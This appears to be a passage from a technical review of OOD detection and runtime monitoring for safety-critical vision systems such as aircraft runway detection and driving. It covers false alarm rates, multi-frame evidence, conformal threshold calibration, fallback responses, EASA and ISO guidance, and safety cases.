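| Fog, strong | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Frosted blur, mild | 27.2% | 22.0% | 14.4% | 22.3% | 9.2% |
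| Frosted blur, strong | 40.7% | 12.4% | 43.3% | 32.4% | 10.4% |
| Noise, mild | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 28.0% | 11.4% |
| Noise, strong | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |

The OOD monitor often removed the hazard by rejecting nearly every image. In strong fog, the network was still right on 70.7% of the images, but the monitor rejected almost all of those too. It did badly on medium-strength frosted blur, where it reduced the hazard only from 38.6% to 32.7%. It rejected about 19% of those images, the same share as for uncorrupted images, so this blur apparently changed the four measured properties very little.

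The model-scope monitor failed in a different way. Under strong noise, it rejected 46% of the correct predictions but only 6% of the wrong ones. This is probably because the network usually found no runway, so the monitor had no box to check. Box-based scores likewise can't flag unknown objects on the road that an object detector misses.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors leave the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use. Their study provides little evidence about other feature-based methods, since the only one it tested was a simple monitor on the logits.

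### How many alarms are real

Published results usually come from test sets with many OOD images. In operation, almost every input is familiar, so even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If $\pi$ is the share of frames that are unfamiliar, $d$ the share of those that the monitor catches and $f$ the share of familiar frames that it flags, then

$$P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

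A camera that takes ten frames per second produces 36,000 frames an hour. With the usual threshold, the monitor wrongly flags 5% of the familiar frames, or about 1,800 an hour. If one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor catches 80% of those, it also raises about 2.9 real alarms an hour, so only about 0.16% of its alarms are real.

To catch 80% of unfamiliar frames and have at least half of its alarms be real, the monitor could flag no more than about 0.008% of familiar frames. FPR95 is a poor guide to whether a detector can do this, because it measures performance at a false alarm rate more than 600 times as high. Such a low rate is also slow to verify. Even if a test produced no false alarms, engineers would need about 37,500 independent familiar frames to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.008%.

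### Combining evidence from several frames

Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so they are not independent. If false alarms come in runs of 20 frames, the 1,800 flagged frames form 90 episodes an hour, which is easier to handle. But the proportion of real alarms may not improve. The 3.6 unfamiliar frames an hour might come from a single object that appears once every ten hours for 3.6 seconds. Those ten hours would then contain 900 false episodes and at most one real one.

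Requiring evidence from several frames can help much more. Suppose the monitor divides the video into one-second windows and raises an alarm only if it flags at least five of the ten frames in a window. If errors were independent from frame to frame, the monitor would raise about one false alarm every four hours and catch 99.4% of unfamiliar objects that stayed visible for a whole window.

Pooling removes random fluctuations but does little about errors that persist across frames, as they often do. A harmless reflection on a wet road can raise the score for many frames in a row, and a scooter whose features resemble a car's in one frame probably has similar features in the next. If each false alarm lasted for an entire window, 5% of windows would still raise a false alarm, or 180 an hour.

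Another approach combines p-values, where a frame's p-value is the chance that a familiar frame would look at least as unusual. Hodge and colleagues describe a detector for time series that combines results from sliding windows with Fisher's method. This adds up the logarithms of the p-values:

$$F = -2 \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p_i$$

Five independent frames, each with a p-value of 0.1, have a combined p-value of about 0.011. At the 5% level, no single frame would raise an alarm, but the five together do. If the five frames are nearly identical, they provide little more evidence than one, and the combined p-value should stay close to 0.1. A detector that ignores this correlation raises too many alarms.

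### Setting a threshold with conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the threshold by ranking a new score among scores from familiar inputs. PLUM does this for objects of similar size, but conformal calibration works with any out-of-distribution (OOD) score.

Engineers first collect $n$ familiar inputs that they did not use to build the detector and compute a score for each, here with a higher score meaning less familiar. For a target false alarm rate $\alpha$, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one at position

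$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. The monitor flags a new input if its score is above the threshold. With 999 calibration inputs and a target of 1%, $k$ is 990. If the new input is also familiar, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, and only the top ten put it above the threshold. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 1%.

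This guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. With a particular set of 999 inputs, the actual rate would usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Very low targets require many more inputs. A target of 0.008% requires at least 12,499, and with exactly that number the threshold is the highest calibration score.

The guarantee also covers only the overall false alarm rate. A monitor could raise false alarms on 0.1% of daytime frames and 9.1% of night-time frames and still average 1% if a tenth of the frames were taken at night. Calibrating separately for day and night would fix this, given enough data for both. The guarantee doesn't limit how many unfamiliar inputs the monitor misses, and even random scores would meet the false alarm target.

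Like PLUM's guarantee, this one requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable. It no longer holds when the vehicle enters a new region, the season changes or a workshop replaces the camera. Engineers also have to recalibrate after updating the network, because its features change. A thousand consecutive frames from one drive are a poor calibration set because they represent only a few scenes.

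The OOD monitor in the runway study shows how inaccurate a threshold can be when conditions differ from those in training. It set its thresholds at ordinary quantiles, and the study gives 1% as an example. Cutting 1% from each end of all four image properties should flag at most 8% of images like those in training, but the monitor flagged 19.1% of the uncorrupted test images. These images showed different runways, and some were outside the landing cone, so they were not exchangeable with the training images.

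### Time to react and a safe fallback

An alarm prevents harm only if the system still has time to do something safer. A car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres per second, so it can travel 30 metres before it starts to brake if the detector must wait for a one-second window of scores to fill. Braking to a stop at 6 metres per second squared then takes another 75 metres. A shorter window reduces the delay but causes more false alarms.

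The monitor's computing time adds to this delay. A safety argument must be based on the monitor's worst-case running time on the vehicle's hardware, not its average. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times and even fewer consider the worst case.

Many studies stop once the detector has raised an alarm, but Ferreira and colleagues also review what the system could do next:

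- Switching to a simpler controller works only if that controller doesn't need the same untrustworthy perception. For complex tasks that depend on cameras, such a controller is hard to build.
- Returning control to a human can be dangerous when the situation requires a fast reaction.
- Emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway.
- A backup or higher-resolution sensor can provide a second look, at the cost of more time or energy.
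- A less specific label, such as "vehicle" when the network can't decide between "car" and "truck", may be enough for safe planning.

The right threshold depends on how the system responds to an alarm. A system that only slows down slightly or checks another sensor can tolerate frequent false alarms, but one that brakes hard cannot. Engineers could use a sensitive threshold to trigger the mild response and a strict one, based on several frames, to trigger the drastic response.

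The consequences of an error vary. Ferreira and colleagues contrast missing a pedestrian crossing the road with mistaking a tree for a street lamp, which might not change the car's behaviour. A monitor that uses distance and speed could limit alarms to errors that matter. Ferreira and colleagues also cite work in which simulations of the whole system revealed safety violations that offline tests had missed, so good results on stored images are not enough to show that a system is safe.

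### What aviation and automotive guidance requires

EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, described the state of its AI guidance in a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities. It wants evidence that an AI system performs safely within its declared operational domain. The questions it suggests for regulators include where the limits of that domain lie, and how an operator will detect and manage data drift, declining performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The paper sets no required detection rate or maximum number of false alarms.

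EASA's more detailed guidance is still developing. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, from March 2024, covers AI that assists humans or works with them. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. A draft Issue 03 followed in June 2026, with comments open until August. It extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent, so the system may no longer be able to fall back on handing control to a pilot.

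Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, summarise this certification guidance as mandatory supervision of environmental conditions during operation, plus a check that these conditions match the training distribution. In the runway study's terms, the first is ODD monitoring and the second is OOD monitoring. Neither requires a detector that uses the network's hidden features.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, add that EASA's guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the ODD. This is hard when the ODD has many parameters, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Dividing each of the landing cone's six parameters into ten intervals gives a million combinations, before counting weather, lighting or the choice of runway. The runway network's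 6,410 training images could cover less than 1% of these.

Developers also have to work out many of the methods themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets high-level objectives but gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into evidence about its AI component. An earlier report, Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II*, treats OOD detection as part of the safety assessment and discusses runtime monitoring for a system that detects other aircraft.

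For road vehicles, the closest counterpart is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It adds guidance on AI to ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from systems that work as designed but don't perform well enough. ISO 21448 addresses hazards such as a fault-free network labeling a scooter as a car.

### OOD detection in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Its claims hold only within the ODD. Hodge and colleagues give OOD detection a role at every stage of building and maintaining that argument:

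| Stage | What OOD detection contributes |
|---|---|
| Specification | A measurable requirement, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate |
| Data collection | Evidence of gaps in the training data or of images that don't belong there |
| Training and testing | Regions of the ODD where the network is unreliable, and a criterion for release |
| Operation | Alarms, records of violated assumptions and a reason to retrain |

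Some researchers warn against treating detection results as a measure of safety, as other authors do when they equate "in-distribution" with "safe". A detector that is right 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%. For a safety-critical system, a low rate of missed OOD inputs matters more than a high AUROC, but too many false alarms can slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

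Some false alarms come from differences that are irrelevant to the task. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A detector that responds to every unfamiliar feature may stop the robot in a building with black ceilings, although the ceiling's color doesn't affect where it can drive. Making detectors sensitive only to relevant features is still an open problem.

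The safety case also has to show how alarms and missed alarms affect the whole system, whereas most research measures only their effect on the network. It has to stay valid as conditions change. If developers retrain the network because alarms have increased, they have to rebuild the monitor and revise the ODD and the safety case that depends on it.
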